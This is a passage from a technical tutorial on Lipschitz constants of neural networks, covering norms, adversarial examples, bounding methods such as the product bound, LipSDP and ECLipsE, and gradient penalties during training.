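# Lipschitz regularisation for stable neural network outputs, from feedforward networks to graph and other non-Euclidean models

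## What the Lipschitz constant says about a network's output

A neural network is a function that takes an input, such as an image or a list of measurements, and computes an output, such as a score for each of several classes. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. If the constant is 5, an input change of size 0.1 can move the output by at most 0.5, whatever the original input and the direction of the change. Lipschitz regularisation means any change to the training loss, the weights or the architecture that keeps this constant small while the network learns.

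The usual reason to control a network's Lipschitz constant is to keep its output stable when the input is disturbed. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) lists other uses, including bounding generalisation (how well a network does on unseen data) and training generative models. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) adds analysing the stability of systems with a neural controller. One definition of fairness, that similar people should receive similar decisions, is itself a Lipschitz condition.

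### The definition depends on two distances

The condition is much older than neural networks. Rudolf Lipschitz, a nineteenth-century professor at Bonn, wrote down a version of it in an 1864 study of Fourier series, and about a decade later used it to settle when a differential equation has exactly one solution. The modern form needs only a distance d_X between inputs and a distance d_Y between outputs. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in limits, call a function f L-Lipschitz if

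d_Y(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ L · d_X(x, x′) for all inputs x and x′.

If some L satisfies this, so does every larger number, so the Lipschitz constant is defined as the smallest L that works. Equivalently, it is the least upper bound of the ratio of output distance to input distance over all pairs of distinct inputs.

A function's Lipschitz constant depends on how distance is measured between inputs and between outputs. For example, if both inputs of f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ rise by t, the output rises by 2t. The maximum norm counts only the largest change in any coordinate, so the input moves by t and the constant is 2. In Euclidean distance, the input moves by √2·t and the constant is √2. If the distance is the sum of the absolute changes, the input moves by 2t and the constant is 1.

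With n inputs instead of two, the three values are n, √n and 1. An ImageNet photograph in a common format consists of 150,528 numbers, so for the plain sum of its pixels the constant is 150,528 in the maximum norm and about 388 in Euclidean distance. Units matter as well: storing pixel values on a scale from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides the constant by 255, provided the outputs stay as they were. A Lipschitz constant quoted without its distances and its input scale therefore means very little. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, deal with this by writing the norms into the symbol, K with the subscript p→q, where p is the norm on the input and q the norm on the output. (The p-norm of a vector adds up the p-th powers of its absolute entries and takes the p-th root. Euclidean length is the case p = 2, and the maximum norm is the limit as p goes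 to infinity.)

### A worst-case guarantee

If a network has Lipschitz constant L, a disturbance of at most ε to its input moves its output by at most Lε. This bound holds for every input and every such disturbance, including one chosen by an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Average sensitivity instead measures how far the output moves under a typical disturbance, and it can be tiny even when the worst case is large.

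A linear function shows how far the worst case can exceed the typical one. Let f(x) = w·x, where w is a vector of length 1 in n dimensions. A disturbance of length ε along w changes the output by ε. A disturbance of the same length in a random direction changes it by only about ε/√n, because it is nearly perpendicular to w. For a 28 × 28 image, n is 784, so the worst case is about 28 times the typical one.

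Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found this gap in real classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and interest in the Lipschitz constants of deep networks largely began with their paper. For a given image x, they looked for the change r with the smallest Euclidean length that would make the network assign a chosen wrong label while x + r remained a valid image. The exact problem is hard, so they solved it approximately with a standard numerical optimiser. They found such a change for every sample they tried on every network they studied. On AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, the changes averaged 0.0065 per pixel (as a root mean square) over 64 examples. They were too small for a viewer to notice, but they made the network label correctly classified photographs as "ostrich". The paper named such inputs adversarial examples. Brau and colleagues, including Battista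 Biggio, report that Biggio and co-workers had independently shown how to evade classifiers in this way, as a security problem.

Testing a network with random noise alone can make it look stable when it isn't. One of the small networks that Szegedy and colleagues trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, made no errors on its training images. Adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel reduced its accuracy on those images to zero. Gaussian noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on only 5 per cent of the images.

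### How to calculate with Lipschitz constants

A linear layer computes f(x) = Wx + b, with a weight matrix W and a fixed offset b. The offset cancels when one output is subtracted from another, so f(x) − f(x′) = W(x − x′). The Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector, called the operator norm of W. *Parseval Networks* (2017) states this for any p-norm. For Euclidean distance, the operator norm is the largest singular value of W, or spectral norm. For the maximum norm, it is the largest row sum of absolute entries. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) has a spectral norm of about 1.62 and a maximum-norm value of 2. Convolutions, the sliding filters of image networks, are also linear, so the same rule applies to them.

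For a nonlinear function, the Jacobian takes the place of W. The Jacobian at a point is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, and it gives the best linear approximation to the function there. On a convex domain, which contains the straight line between any two of its points, the Lipschitz constant equals the largest norm of the Jacobian (strictly, the supremum). Along the line from x to x′, each small step changes the output by at most the Jacobian norm at that point times the length of the step, so the total change is at most the largest norm times the distance from x to x′. No smaller constant works, because where the norm is close to its largest value, two nearby points can differ in output by almost that value times the distance between them.

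The convexity of the domain matters because a function that equals 0 on one interval and 1 on another, separate interval has zero derivative everywhere on its domain but a nonzero Lipschitz constant.

ReLU, the most common activation function, replaces each negative number with zero: ReLU(a) = max(0, a). It never moves two numbers further apart, and it preserves the distance between two positive numbers, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. The constant is also 1 for vectors in any p-norm, since ReLU acts on each entry separately. The Jacobian formula still applies even though ReLU has no derivative at zero, because by Rademacher's theorem a Lipschitz function has a derivative almost everywhere, and Scaman and Virmaux take the supremum over the points where it exists.

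Constants multiply when functions follow one another. If g comes after f, then f magnifies a distance by at most Lip(f), and g magnifies the result by at most Lip(g), so

Lip(g ∘ f) ≤ Lip(g) · Lip(f).

For a network of linear layers with ReLU in between, the Lipschitz constant is thus at most the product of the weight matrices' operator norms, called the product bound. Brau and colleagues point out that, for this reason, every feedforward network built from standard layers other than attention layers has a finite constant.

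Szegedy and colleagues used the rule to explain their findings. They computed an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of each layer of AlexNet: 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected ones. None of these bounds exceeds 11, but their product is about 790,000.

They noted that a small enough bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large bound does not prove that any exist. The bounds also did not explain their finding that adversarial examples often carry over from one network to another. When they took adversarial changes made for one digit-recognition network and enlarged them to size 0.1, a second network trained on entirely different images misclassified 43 per cent of the altered images, compared with 2.7 per cent under noise of the same size. Still, they suggested penalising each layer's bound during training, and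 Lipschitz regularisation developed from that idea.

For a classifier's predictions to be stable, its Lipschitz constant must be small relative to the margin, the gap between the highest class score and the second highest. Multiplying every output by 0.01 reduces the constant a hundredfold, but every predicted class stays the same and is exactly as easy to flip. The certified radius, within which the prediction cannot change, therefore depends on both the constant and the margin. However, Khromov and Singh (2023) note in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* that a constant close to zero over the whole input space would make the network useless, since its output would hardly depend on its input.

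The composition rule gives an upper bound that can be loose even for a very small network. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) uses the example of the absolute value, which a network can compute as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer maps x to the pair (x, −x) and has constant 1 in the maximum norm. The last layer adds two numbers and has constant 2. The product bound is therefore 2, but the absolute value has constant 1. The bound allows for both hidden units passing on a change in full, but one of them always outputs zero.

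### Global and local constants

A local Lipschitz constant covers only a stated region around one input, whereas the global constant discussed so far covers all possible inputs. The function f(x) = x² has no finite global constant, because it keeps getting steeper, but on the interval from 2.9 to 3.1 its constant is 6.2. *RecurJac* (2018) defines the local constant of a network as the largest Jacobian norm over the region, and bounds it by finding a lower and an upper limit for each entry of the Jacobian.

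A local constant never exceeds the global one, and it can be far smaller if the network is steep only in places that real data never reach. But it bounds output changes only for inputs that stay inside the region, and each new input needs its own calculation. The Jacobian at the centre of the region is not enough to determine the local constant. For example, ReLU has slope 0 at −0.01, but its local constant within 0.1 of that point is 1, because the region includes positive numbers.

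### Constants, bounds and estimates

Papers often use "Lipschitz constant" for the exact constant, an upper bound on it, or an estimate of it. The exact constant is rarely available, since computing it is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks, as Scaman and Virmaux proved. A Lipschitz bound is a number proved to be at least as large as the constant, and the product bound is the simplest. An estimate is a value without such a proof, often the largest Jacobian norm over a sample of points. Because a sample can miss the steepest point, this kind of estimate can be too low but not too high, apart from rounding. It can therefore show that a network is unstable, but not that it is stable.

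Khromov and Singh compared an estimate from training data with the product bound on a problem small enough to check by dense sampling. They trained a ReLU network to separate three classes of points in a square until it classified all of its training data correctly. The largest Jacobian norm was 135.8 at the training points and 144.2 over a sample of one million points across the square. The product bound, a proven upper limit, was 389.1. The training-data estimate of the Lipschitz constant was therefore at least about 6 per cent too low, and the product bound was probably two to three times the true value.

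The gap between the sampled value and the product bound is much wider in large networks. For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, Khromov and Singh found a gap of about 40 orders of magnitude, and the product bound was around 10²⁷ even before training. They then tested whether sampling had missed larger values in a smaller network, ResNet18, by blending the 1,000 training images with the highest Jacobian norms. The norms shifted upwards by less than a factor of two. They conclude that the sampled value reflects the network's behaviour near its data far better than the product bound does, and this seems right on their evidence. The sampled value is still not a guarantee, because an attacker can use inputs that are not blends of training images.

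Empirical estimates of the Lipschitz constant also depend heavily on how one samples points. For convolutional networks, *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports an empirically computed constant about three orders of magnitude below the largest local constant. The local constant was large only in a small neighbourhood around each sample, so comparing points further apart can miss it.

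Some papers report the average Jacobian norm over a data set, which measures average sensitivity. It is even further from a guarantee than the sampled maximum, and Khromov and Singh warn that it can be well below that maximum.

### Two meanings of "non-Euclidean"

In this field, "non-Euclidean" can describe either the data or the distance. Graphs, strings of text and points on a curved surface are non-Euclidean data because they do not come as vectors on a fixed grid of coordinates. The distance is non-Euclidean when someone measures ordinary vectors with, for example, the maximum norm.

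Data can be non-Euclidean without the distance being non-Euclidean, and vice versa. If each pixel of an image may change by up to 0.01, the data lie on an ordinary grid but the change is measured with a non-Euclidean distance. A molecule with fixed bonds is non-Euclidean data, even when the numbers attached to its atoms are compared by Euclidean distance. Using "non-Euclidean" only for the data and calling each distance by its own name is clearest.

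The definition of the Lipschitz constant covers all of these cases because it requires only distances. For strings, the distance might be the fewest single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, and for points on a sphere, the length of the shortest path along the surface. The rules for matrices and Jacobians also require subtracting one input from another, which is not possible for inputs such as sentences.

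Graphs fall partly within reach of those rules. A graph is a set of nodes, some pairs of which have an edge between them, like atoms and bonds or people and friendships. Number the nodes from 1 to n. The adjacency matrix A is the n × n table with a 1 in row i and column j if an edge joins nodes i and j, and a 0 otherwise. Each node also carries d numbers, its features, and these form the rows of an n × d matrix X. A graph neural network (GNN) updates the features of each node from its own features and those of its neighbours. A basic graph convolution layer does so in one step:

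X ↦ ReLU(SXW).

The aggregation matrix S sets how each node combines the features around it. It may be A itself, A with ones on the diagonal so that each node keeps its own features, or a normalised version that prevents large sums at well-connected nodes. Multiplying by S mixes the rows of X, which represent nodes, while multiplying by the learned weight matrix W mixes the columns in the same way for every node.

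For example, suppose three nodes in a line have the features 1, 0 and 2, S is A with ones on the diagonal, and W is the single number 1. One layer gives 1, 3 and 2, and a second gives 4, 6 and 5. If the first node's feature rises from 1 to 1.5, the first two nodes change after one layer and all three change after two, giving an output of 5, 7 and 5.5. The input change of 0.5 has become an output change of Euclidean length 1.5, three times as large. Since the only learned weight is 1, this magnification comes entirely from S.

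If the edges are fixed, S is a constant matrix and SXW is linear in X, so the rules for ordinary layers apply unchanged to the node features. If the edges can change, S changes with them and the input is the graph itself, so defining the Lipschitz constant requires a distance between graphs.

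## Bounding the constant of a feedforward network

The cheapest Lipschitz bound for a feedforward network takes one number per layer, and the tightest ones require an optimisation over all the hidden units at once. A network with two hidden units is small enough to compare the methods by hand:

f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x), with W₁ = diag(2, 1) and W₂ = (1, 3).

The network computes f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁) + 3·ReLU(x₂). The spectral norms of W₁ and W₂ are 2 and √10, so the product bound in Euclidean distance is 2√10, or about 6.32.

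Each hidden unit either passes its input on or outputs zero, so the gradient of f can only be (2, 3), (2, 0), (0, 3) or (0, 0). The longest of these has length √13, about 3.61, and f has this gradient wherever both inputs are positive, so the exact constant is √13. The product bound is 75 per cent too high because W₁ stretches the first coordinate most and W₂ depends mainly on the second, but multiplying their norms treats these directions as if they were the same.

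### Computing the product bound

Power iteration finds the spectral norm of a dense layer using only matrix-vector products. It starts with a random vector u of length 1. Each round computes v = Wu, then Wᵀv, and rescales the result to length 1 to get the new u. Before rescaling, a round multiplies the part of u along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the direction with the largest singular value comes to dominate. The length of Wu then approaches the spectral norm.

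The matrix W with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) has spectral norm 1.6180. Power iteration starting from u = (1, 0) gives successive lengths of Wu of 1, 1.5811 and 1.6172. These lengths never exceed the spectral norm, which is the most W can stretch a vector of length 1. Stopping early therefore gives an estimate that is slightly too low, and the error carries over to any guarantee based on it. Convergence is slow when the two largest singular values are close together. The iteration can also fail to find the spectral norm. With W = diag(2, 1) and a start at (0, 1), every round returns 1 instead of 2. A random start avoids this in practice.

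Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm of W, written σ here, from above. It starts with G₁ = WᵀW and squares repeatedly, so that G₂ = G₁², G₃ = G₂², and so on. The spectral norm of Gₖ is then σ raised to the power 2ᵏ. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, is never smaller than the spectral norm, so the 2ᵏ-th root of the Frobenius norm of Gₖ is an upper bound on σ.

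For the same matrix, the Frobenius norm is 1.7321, one step lowers the bound to 1.6266, and a second lowers it to 1.6181. The overestimate shrinks quickly because a matrix of rank r has a Frobenius norm at most √r times its spectral norm, and taking the root shrinks that factor too. For rank 1,000, ten steps leave an error of at most 0.34 per cent. The entries grow or shrink so fast that an implementation must rescale them at each step and record the scaling factor. Each step multiplies two matrices, which takes about n³ operations for an n × n layer, compared with about n² for a round of power iteration, but every intermediate value is a valid bound, apart from rounding.

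Writing out the matrix of a convolution is impractical. A 3 × 3 convolution with 64 input and 64 output channels on a 32 × 32 image has 36,864 weights, but its matrix would have 65,536 rows and as many columns, about 4.3 billion entries. Power iteration does not need this matrix because it only applies the convolution and its transpose. If the filter wraps around at the image borders, a Fourier transform also gives the spectral norm exactly. It splits the layer into 1,024 separate 64 × 64 matrices, one for each spatial frequency, and the layer's spectral norm is the largest of their spectral norms. A convolution with zero padding is part of a wrap-around convolution on a slightly larger image, so the spectral norm of the larger convolution is an upper bound on that of the zero-padded one.

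Flattening a convolution's filter into a small matrix and taking that matrix's norm can underestimate the norm of the convolution. For example, a single 3 × 3 filter that averages nine pixels has every weight equal to 1/9, so it flattens to a vector of length 1/3. But the convolution leaves a uniform image unchanged, so its norm is at least 1. For 3 × 3 filters that move one pixel at a time, three times the norm of the flattened matrix is always a valid upper bound.

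Residual networks add each block's input back to its output, so a block computes x + g(x), where g is the branch with the learned weights. By the triangle inequality, the block's Lipschitz constant is at most 1 + Lip(g). This bound can be far too high if the branch cancels part of the input. With g(x) = −x/2, the bound is 1.5, but the block halves its input, so its actual constant is 0.5. The bound also can't fall below 1, however small the branches are, and it grows with depth. Fifty blocks whose branches each have constant 0.1 get a bound of 1.1⁵⁰, about 117.

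### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

In principle, listing all the gradients, as in the two-unit example, works for any ReLU network. For a fixed set of active hidden units, the network is linear and its Jacobian is constant. The Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm among the Jacobians of the activation patterns that occur on some region of inputs. A layer of 50 units can have up to 2⁵⁰ patterns, about 10¹⁵. With only two inputs, the same layer has at most 1,276 patterns, because 50 lines can cut a plane into at most 1,276 pieces. Listing patterns therefore remains feasible for networks with very few inputs.

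Scaman and Virmaux's NP-hardness result means that a fast algorithm for the exact Lipschitz constant would also quickly solve a large class of problems that no known algorithm solves quickly. The difficulty can be seen in a network built from a connected graph, with one input per edge and one hidden unit per node. Each input has weight +1 to the hidden unit at one end of its edge, −1 to the unit at the other end, and 0 to all other units. The output is the sum of the hidden units.

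When the units in a set S are on, the gradient is the sum of their weight vectors. An edge with both ends in S contributes +1 − 1 = 0, and an edge with exactly one end in S contributes +1 or −1. The squared length of the gradient is therefore the number of edges between S and the remaining nodes. Every pattern with at least one unit on and one off occurs for some input, so the squared Lipschitz constant equals the largest number of edges that can be cut by dividing the nodes into two groups. Finding this number is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard. For a triangle the maximum cut is 2, so the network's constant is √2, while its product bound is 3.

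The same construction limits how well a fast algorithm can approximate the constant. Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to approximate the maximum cut to within a factor of 16/17 or closer. Taking square roots shows that it is also NP-hard to approximate the Lipschitz constant of an arbitrary two-layer ReLU network to within 3 per cent.

Looser approximations are possible in some cases. Suppose that a two-layer network has one output and that all activation patterns occur, as they do when the rows of W₁ are linearly independent. Finding the constant then amounts to choosing, from a fixed set of vectors, the subset with the longest sum. By a theorem of Yurii Nesterov on such quadratic problems, a semidefinite program (a kind of convex optimisation) gives an upper bound at most √(π/2), or about 1.25, times the exact constant. The constant can be much harder to approximate for other distances.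 For the maximum norm, Jordan and Dimakis proved in 2020 that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm for general ReLU networks can guarantee an approximation even to within a factor somewhat below the number of inputs. They also gave an exact method for that norm, a mixed-integer linear program, whose running time can grow exponentially.

Scaman and Virmaux's practical method, SeqLip, splits the network between layers and searches for the worst activation pattern of each piece. Except on small layers, the search is greedy and can miss that pattern. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) point out in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* that the result in that case is not guaranteed to be an upper bound, although in practice it often is.

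### LipSDP: one inequality for the whole network

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* introduced LipSDP, the basis of most later work on Euclidean bounds. It avoids activation patterns altogether by using a single fact about each hidden unit. Compare two inputs to the network, and let Δv be the difference between the values that enter a unit and Δz the difference between the values that leave it. For ReLU, Δz is always between 0 and 1 times Δv, so

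Δz (Δv − Δz) ≥ 0.

The same holds for sigmoid and tanh, whose slopes also lie between 0 and 1. For an activation with slopes between α and β, the condition becomes (Δz − αΔv)(βΔv − Δz) ≥ 0.

Take a network with one hidden layer. Let Δx be the difference between the inputs, so that the hidden layer receives Δv = W₁Δx and the output changes by Δy = W₂Δz. The offsets cancel. Choose a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 for each hidden unit, and suppose that for some number ρ

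‖Δy‖² − ρ‖Δx‖² + 2 Σᵢ λᵢ Δzᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δzᵢ) ≤ 0

for every Δx and every Δz, including values that the network could never produce. For differences that it does produce, the slope condition makes the sum non-negative. The first two terms must then add up to zero or less, so ‖Δy‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖², and √ρ is a Lipschitz bound.

The left-hand side is a quadratic expression in Δx and Δz. With the weights λᵢ on the diagonal of a matrix T, its coefficients form the matrix

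M(ρ, T) = [ −ρI , W₁ᵀT ; TW₁ , −2T + W₂ᵀW₂ ],

where the semicolon separates the two rows of blocks. The expression never exceeds zero exactly when M is negative semidefinite, meaning that it has no positive eigenvalue. The entries of M depend linearly on ρ and T. Finding the smallest possible ρ is therefore a semidefinite program, and standard solvers can find its global minimum. Any ρ and T that satisfy the condition already give a valid bound, so a solution need not be optimal to be useful. For more layers, the sum runs over all the hidden units in the network.

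In the two-unit example, ρ = 13 and T = diag(13/4, 13) satisfy the condition. Substituting them and completing the squares turns the left-hand side into

−13(Δx₁ − Δz₁/2)² − 13(Δx₂ − Δz₂)² − (1.5Δz₁ − 2Δz₂)²,

which is never positive. This proves a bound of √13, and no smaller one is possible because √13 is the exact constant. All three squares vanish when both units are on and the input moves in the direction (2, 3), the steepest direction.

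LipSDP also gives the exact constant, 1, for the absolute value written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where the product bound is 2. It is not exact for ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x and so also has constant 1. The smallest ρ is then 4, which gives a bound of 2, the same as the product bound. The bound is loose because the slope condition applies to each unit separately, so it allows both units to have slope 1 at once, although exactly one is active at any nonzero input.

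In the original LipSDP experiments, on MNIST classifiers with five hidden layers and test accuracy above 97 per cent, LipSDP gave tighter bounds than SeqLip and CPLip, a method by Combettes and Pesquet whose computation grows exponentially with the number of layers. The paper concludes that its bounds nearly equal the true constants because they are close to the spectral norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which it uses as a lower bound on the true constant. This norm isn't always a lower bound for ReLU networks, since in the last example the product of the weight matrices is 2 but the constant is 1. The norm is, however, a lower limit on the value LipSDP can return, because the slope condition also holds for an activation that leaves its input unchanged. The experiments therefore show that LipSDP's bounds were close to the smallest it could return, but not how close they were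 to the networks' true constants.

The bound is for Euclidean distance. If the input disturbance is measured in the maximum norm instead, the bound grows by a factor of √n for n inputs, or 28 for an MNIST image.

### Variants, cost and a withdrawn claim

The version with a separate λᵢ for every hidden unit is called LipSDP-Neuron. LipSDP-Layer needs less computation because it uses a single λ for each layer. In the two-unit example, this raises the bound from 3.61 to about 4.48, because the tighter bound needs different λ values for the unit with incoming weight 2 and the unit with incoming weight 1.

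In both variants, the running time depends mainly on the size of the matrix M, whose side is the number of inputs plus the number of hidden units. On a nine-core computer, LipSDP-Neuron took 5.2 seconds for a one-hidden-layer network with 500 hidden units and 735 seconds for one with 3,000, so six times as many units took about 140 times as long. LipSDP-Layer has far fewer unknowns but still took 473 seconds for the larger network, only about a third less. On a graph, every node adds its own copy of the hidden units to M.

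LipSDP can split a deep network into short groups of consecutive layers, bound each group separately, and multiply the bounds. With five layers per group, LipSDP-Neuron bounded a network of 500 layers of 100 units each in about 12 minutes. But multiplying the bounds brings back the weakness of the product bound wherever the network is split.

The original paper also proposed a third variant, LipSDP-Network, with extra conditions linking pairs of units, and presented it as the most accurate. It is not valid. The extra condition for units 1 and 2 amounts to

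(Δz₁ − Δz₂)(Δv₁ − Δv₂ − Δz₁ + Δz₂) ≥ 0.

Suppose the input to one ReLU unit rises from 0 to 1, while the input to another rises from −1 to 0. Both inputs change by 1, but the outputs change by 1 and 0, so the left-hand side is −1. Xue and colleagues note that Pauli and co-workers published a counterexample to the original claim, which has since been corrected in the LipSDP paper. In general, only the versions with a diagonal T, which has one weight per unit or per layer, give a proven bound.

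This also undercuts part of Xue and colleagues' results. They report that bounds fell by at least a factor of ten as they linked more neighbouring units, but those lower values are not proven bounds. Their method for speeding up LipSDP does not depend on the links and remains valid.

### Breaking the program into smaller pieces

Chordal-LipSDP, the method of Xue and colleagues, uses the fact that M is mostly zeros in a deep network, because each layer interacts directly only with the layers before and after it. The pattern of zeros defines a graph with one node for each row of M and an edge wherever the corresponding entry can be nonzero. This graph is chordal, meaning that every cycle of four or more nodes has an edge that cuts across it. By a known theorem, M is therefore negative semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of smaller negative semidefinite matrices, one for each maximal group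 of fully connected nodes. In this case, each group consists of two consecutive layers.

For their largest test network, which had two inputs and 49 hidden layers of 50 units, the decomposition replaces one condition on a 2,452-row matrix with 49 conditions on matrices of at most 100 rows. The two programs have the same optimal value, so the decomposition loses no accuracy. On 50 random networks, the decomposed version was much faster at depths above 20, but not necessarily at depths of 10 or less, because splitting the matrix adds constraints. The product bound took less than 0.1 seconds on every network.

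Polynomial optimisation can also bound the constant. In the two-unit example, let s₁ and s₂ be the slopes of the two ReLUs, each between 0 and 1. The gradient is (2s₁, 3s₂), so its squared length is the polynomial 4s₁² + 9s₂², whose maximum is 13. For deeper networks the polynomial's degree rises with the number of layers, and maximising it exactly is again hard. LiPopt, a method by Latorre, Rolland and Cevher, therefore solves a series of relaxed problems. It works for both the Euclidean and the maximum norm. Xue and colleagues report that LipSDP gave tighter bounds than LiPopt in experiments with Euclidean distance, so LiPopt is more useful for the maximum norm.

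A third approach works through the network one layer at a time. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, extend a method of this kind, ECLipsE, which they published in 2024. At each layer i it keeps a matrix Mᵢ that limits how far that layer's output can move:

Δzᵢᵀ Mᵢ Δzᵢ ≤ ‖Δx‖².

At the input, M₀ is the identity matrix. For ReLU, combining this inequality with the slope condition gives the rule for the next layer,

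Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼ ΛᵢWᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹WᵢᵀΛᵢ,

where Λᵢ is a diagonal matrix of non-negative weights, which the method must choose so that Mᵢ has only positive eigenvalues. After the last hidden layer, the bound is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of W_N M_{N−1}⁻¹ W_Nᵀ, where W_N is the output matrix.

In the two-unit example, Λ₁ = diag(1/2, 2) gives M₁ = diag(1/4, 1). The final step gives 1/(1/4) + 9/1 = 13, so the bound is √13 again. ECLipsE-Fast computes one weight per layer from a closed formula instead of solving an optimisation problem. For the same example, the formula gives Λ₁ = ½I, so M₁ = diag(0.25, 0.4375) and the bound is about 4.96.

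The sequence of small conditions is equivalent to the large one. However, ECLipsE chooses each Λᵢ by looking only one layer ahead, rather than choosing them all jointly, so its bound for a deep network can be higher than LipSDP's. The table compares hand-calculated global bounds for the two-unit example with values and run times that Xu and Sivaranjani measured on a random ReLU network with 20 layers of 40 units, five inputs and two outputs.

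| Method | Two-unit example | 20 layers of 40 units | Run time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 6.32 | 5,187 | not listed |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 4.96 | 50.8 | 0.03 |
| LipSDP-Layer | 4.48 | 10.9 | 32.2 |
| ECLipsE | 3.61 | 10.6 | 22.8 |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 3.61 | 3.19 | 51.1 |

On the deeper network, ECLipsE-Fast gave a bound 99 per cent lower than the product bound in a fraction of a second. LipSDP-Neuron lowered the bound by another factor of 16 but took almost a minute. This difference in time matters more for repeated use, such as inside a training loop, than for a single check of a finished network.

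In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests with 40 units per layer, going from 10 to 20 layers raised LipSDP-Neuron's run time from 7.2 to 51.1 seconds, a factor of seven. That is close to cubic growth, in line with the polynomial running time of standard solvers for semidefinite programs. The timings don't show the exponential growth with depth that Xu and Sivaranjani attribute to LipSDP, but the growth is still far steeper than for ECLipsE, whose run time roughly doubled from 10.3 to 22.8 seconds.

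All of these programs rely on numerical solvers, which satisfy a matrix condition only up to a small tolerance, so a solver's answer proves the bound only after a separate check of the condition. Xu and Sivaranjani's new method performs this check at every layer and uses a closed formula if the check fails.

### Local bounds

ECLipsE-Gen-Local, the new method, bounds the constant within a ball around one input. It first runs the centre of the ball through the network. At each layer, the recursion gives a Lipschitz bound for the value entering each unit. Multiplying this bound by the ball's radius limits how far the value can move from where it is at the centre. If the resulting interval is entirely positive, a ReLU unit has slope 1 throughout the ball, and if it is entirely negative, the slope is 0. For smooth activations such as tanh, the interval narrows the range of possible slopes, and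 the next layer uses this narrower range.

In the two-unit example, take the ball of radius 0.5 around (1, −1). The first unit's input is 2 at the centre and changes by at most 2 × 0.5 = 1, so it stays between 1 and 3 and the unit is always on. The second unit's input stays between −1.5 and −0.5, so that unit is always off. The network is therefore linear in this ball with gradient (2, 0), and its local constant is 2 instead of 3.61.

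How much a local bound helps depends on the size of the region. Xu and Sivaranjani tested a random 30-layer network with 128 units per layer and leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero. The network's product bound was about 3 × 10¹⁰, but its gradient norm at the centre of the ball they studied was 0.0015. As they shrank the ball's radius from 5 to 1/3125, the bound from their most accurate variant fell by many orders of magnitude, with a sharp drop at radius 1/25, and approached the gradient norm. The local constant cannot be smaller than this norm, so the bound was nearly exact for the smallest balls.

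A local bound can be higher than a global one from a better method. For a ReLU network with 5 layers of 40 units, the most accurate local variant gave 4.57 within a ball of radius 1, while LipSDP-Neuron gave 3.77 for all inputs. The narrower slopes did not make up for the accuracy lost by choosing the weights one layer at a time. Both bounds are valid within the ball, so one can use the smaller. For the 20-layer network in the table, the local bound is lower, at 0.17 compared with 3.19 for LipSDP. At greater depths, Xu and Sivaranjani report local bounds more than 10⁷ and even 10⁹ times smaller than those of LipSDP-Neuron with the network split into ten-layer sections. These ratios compare a local constant with a global one, and they come from random networks that happen to be almost flat near the chosen point, so they are weak evidence of how much the method would gain on a trained classifier.

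In a more informative test, Xu and Sivaranjani trained an MNIST classifier with three hidden layers of 128 units, using a penalty on the size of its Jacobian. At 20 sampled points, they bounded the local Lipschitz constant on balls of eight radii, from 1/2 down to 1/256. They then divided the margin by √2 times each bound to get a certified radius. Shrinking the ball lowers the constant but also caps the certified radius. The mean certified radius was 6.14 times the one obtained from the global product bound of 236.4.

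This gain comes partly from the recursion, which is tighter than the product bound even over the whole input space, and partly from restricting the recursion to a ball, which tightens it further. Certified radii from a global LipSDP bound on the same network would have separated the two effects. The figure of 6.14 is also rough, because it comes from 20 points and a single network trained to be smooth, and it may not hold for a classifier trained without the penalty.

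## Limiting the constant during training

Ordinary training does not limit a network's Lipschitz constant, so even a tight bound on the finished network may be too large to be useful. To prevent this, one can add a penalty to the loss, correct the weights after each step, compute the weights by a formula that limits them, or change the optimiser's update rule. A penalty only discourages a large constant, while the other methods can hold it below a chosen limit throughout training.

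### Penalising the gradient

A Jacobian penalty adds λ‖J(x)‖², averaged over the training points, to the loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty and the norm is usually the Frobenius norm. For a network with one output, this is called a gradient penalty. Computing the full Jacobian takes one backward pass per output, which is too slow for a classifier with a thousand classes. It is faster to draw a random unit vector v and compute Jᵀv in a single backward pass. With m outputs, m‖Jᵀv‖² equals ‖J‖² on average. The optimiser must then differentiate this quantity with respect to the weights, so a training step takes roughly twice as much computation as usual.

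A gradient penalty acts only at the points where it is evaluated during training. For example, the function f(x) = ReLU(100(x − 0.4)) − ReLU(100(x − 0.5)) is 0 up to x = 0.4, rises to 10 at x = 0.5 and stays there. If the penalty is evaluated only at the training points 0 and 1, it is zero because the gradient is zero at both, even though the function's Lipschitz constant is 100.

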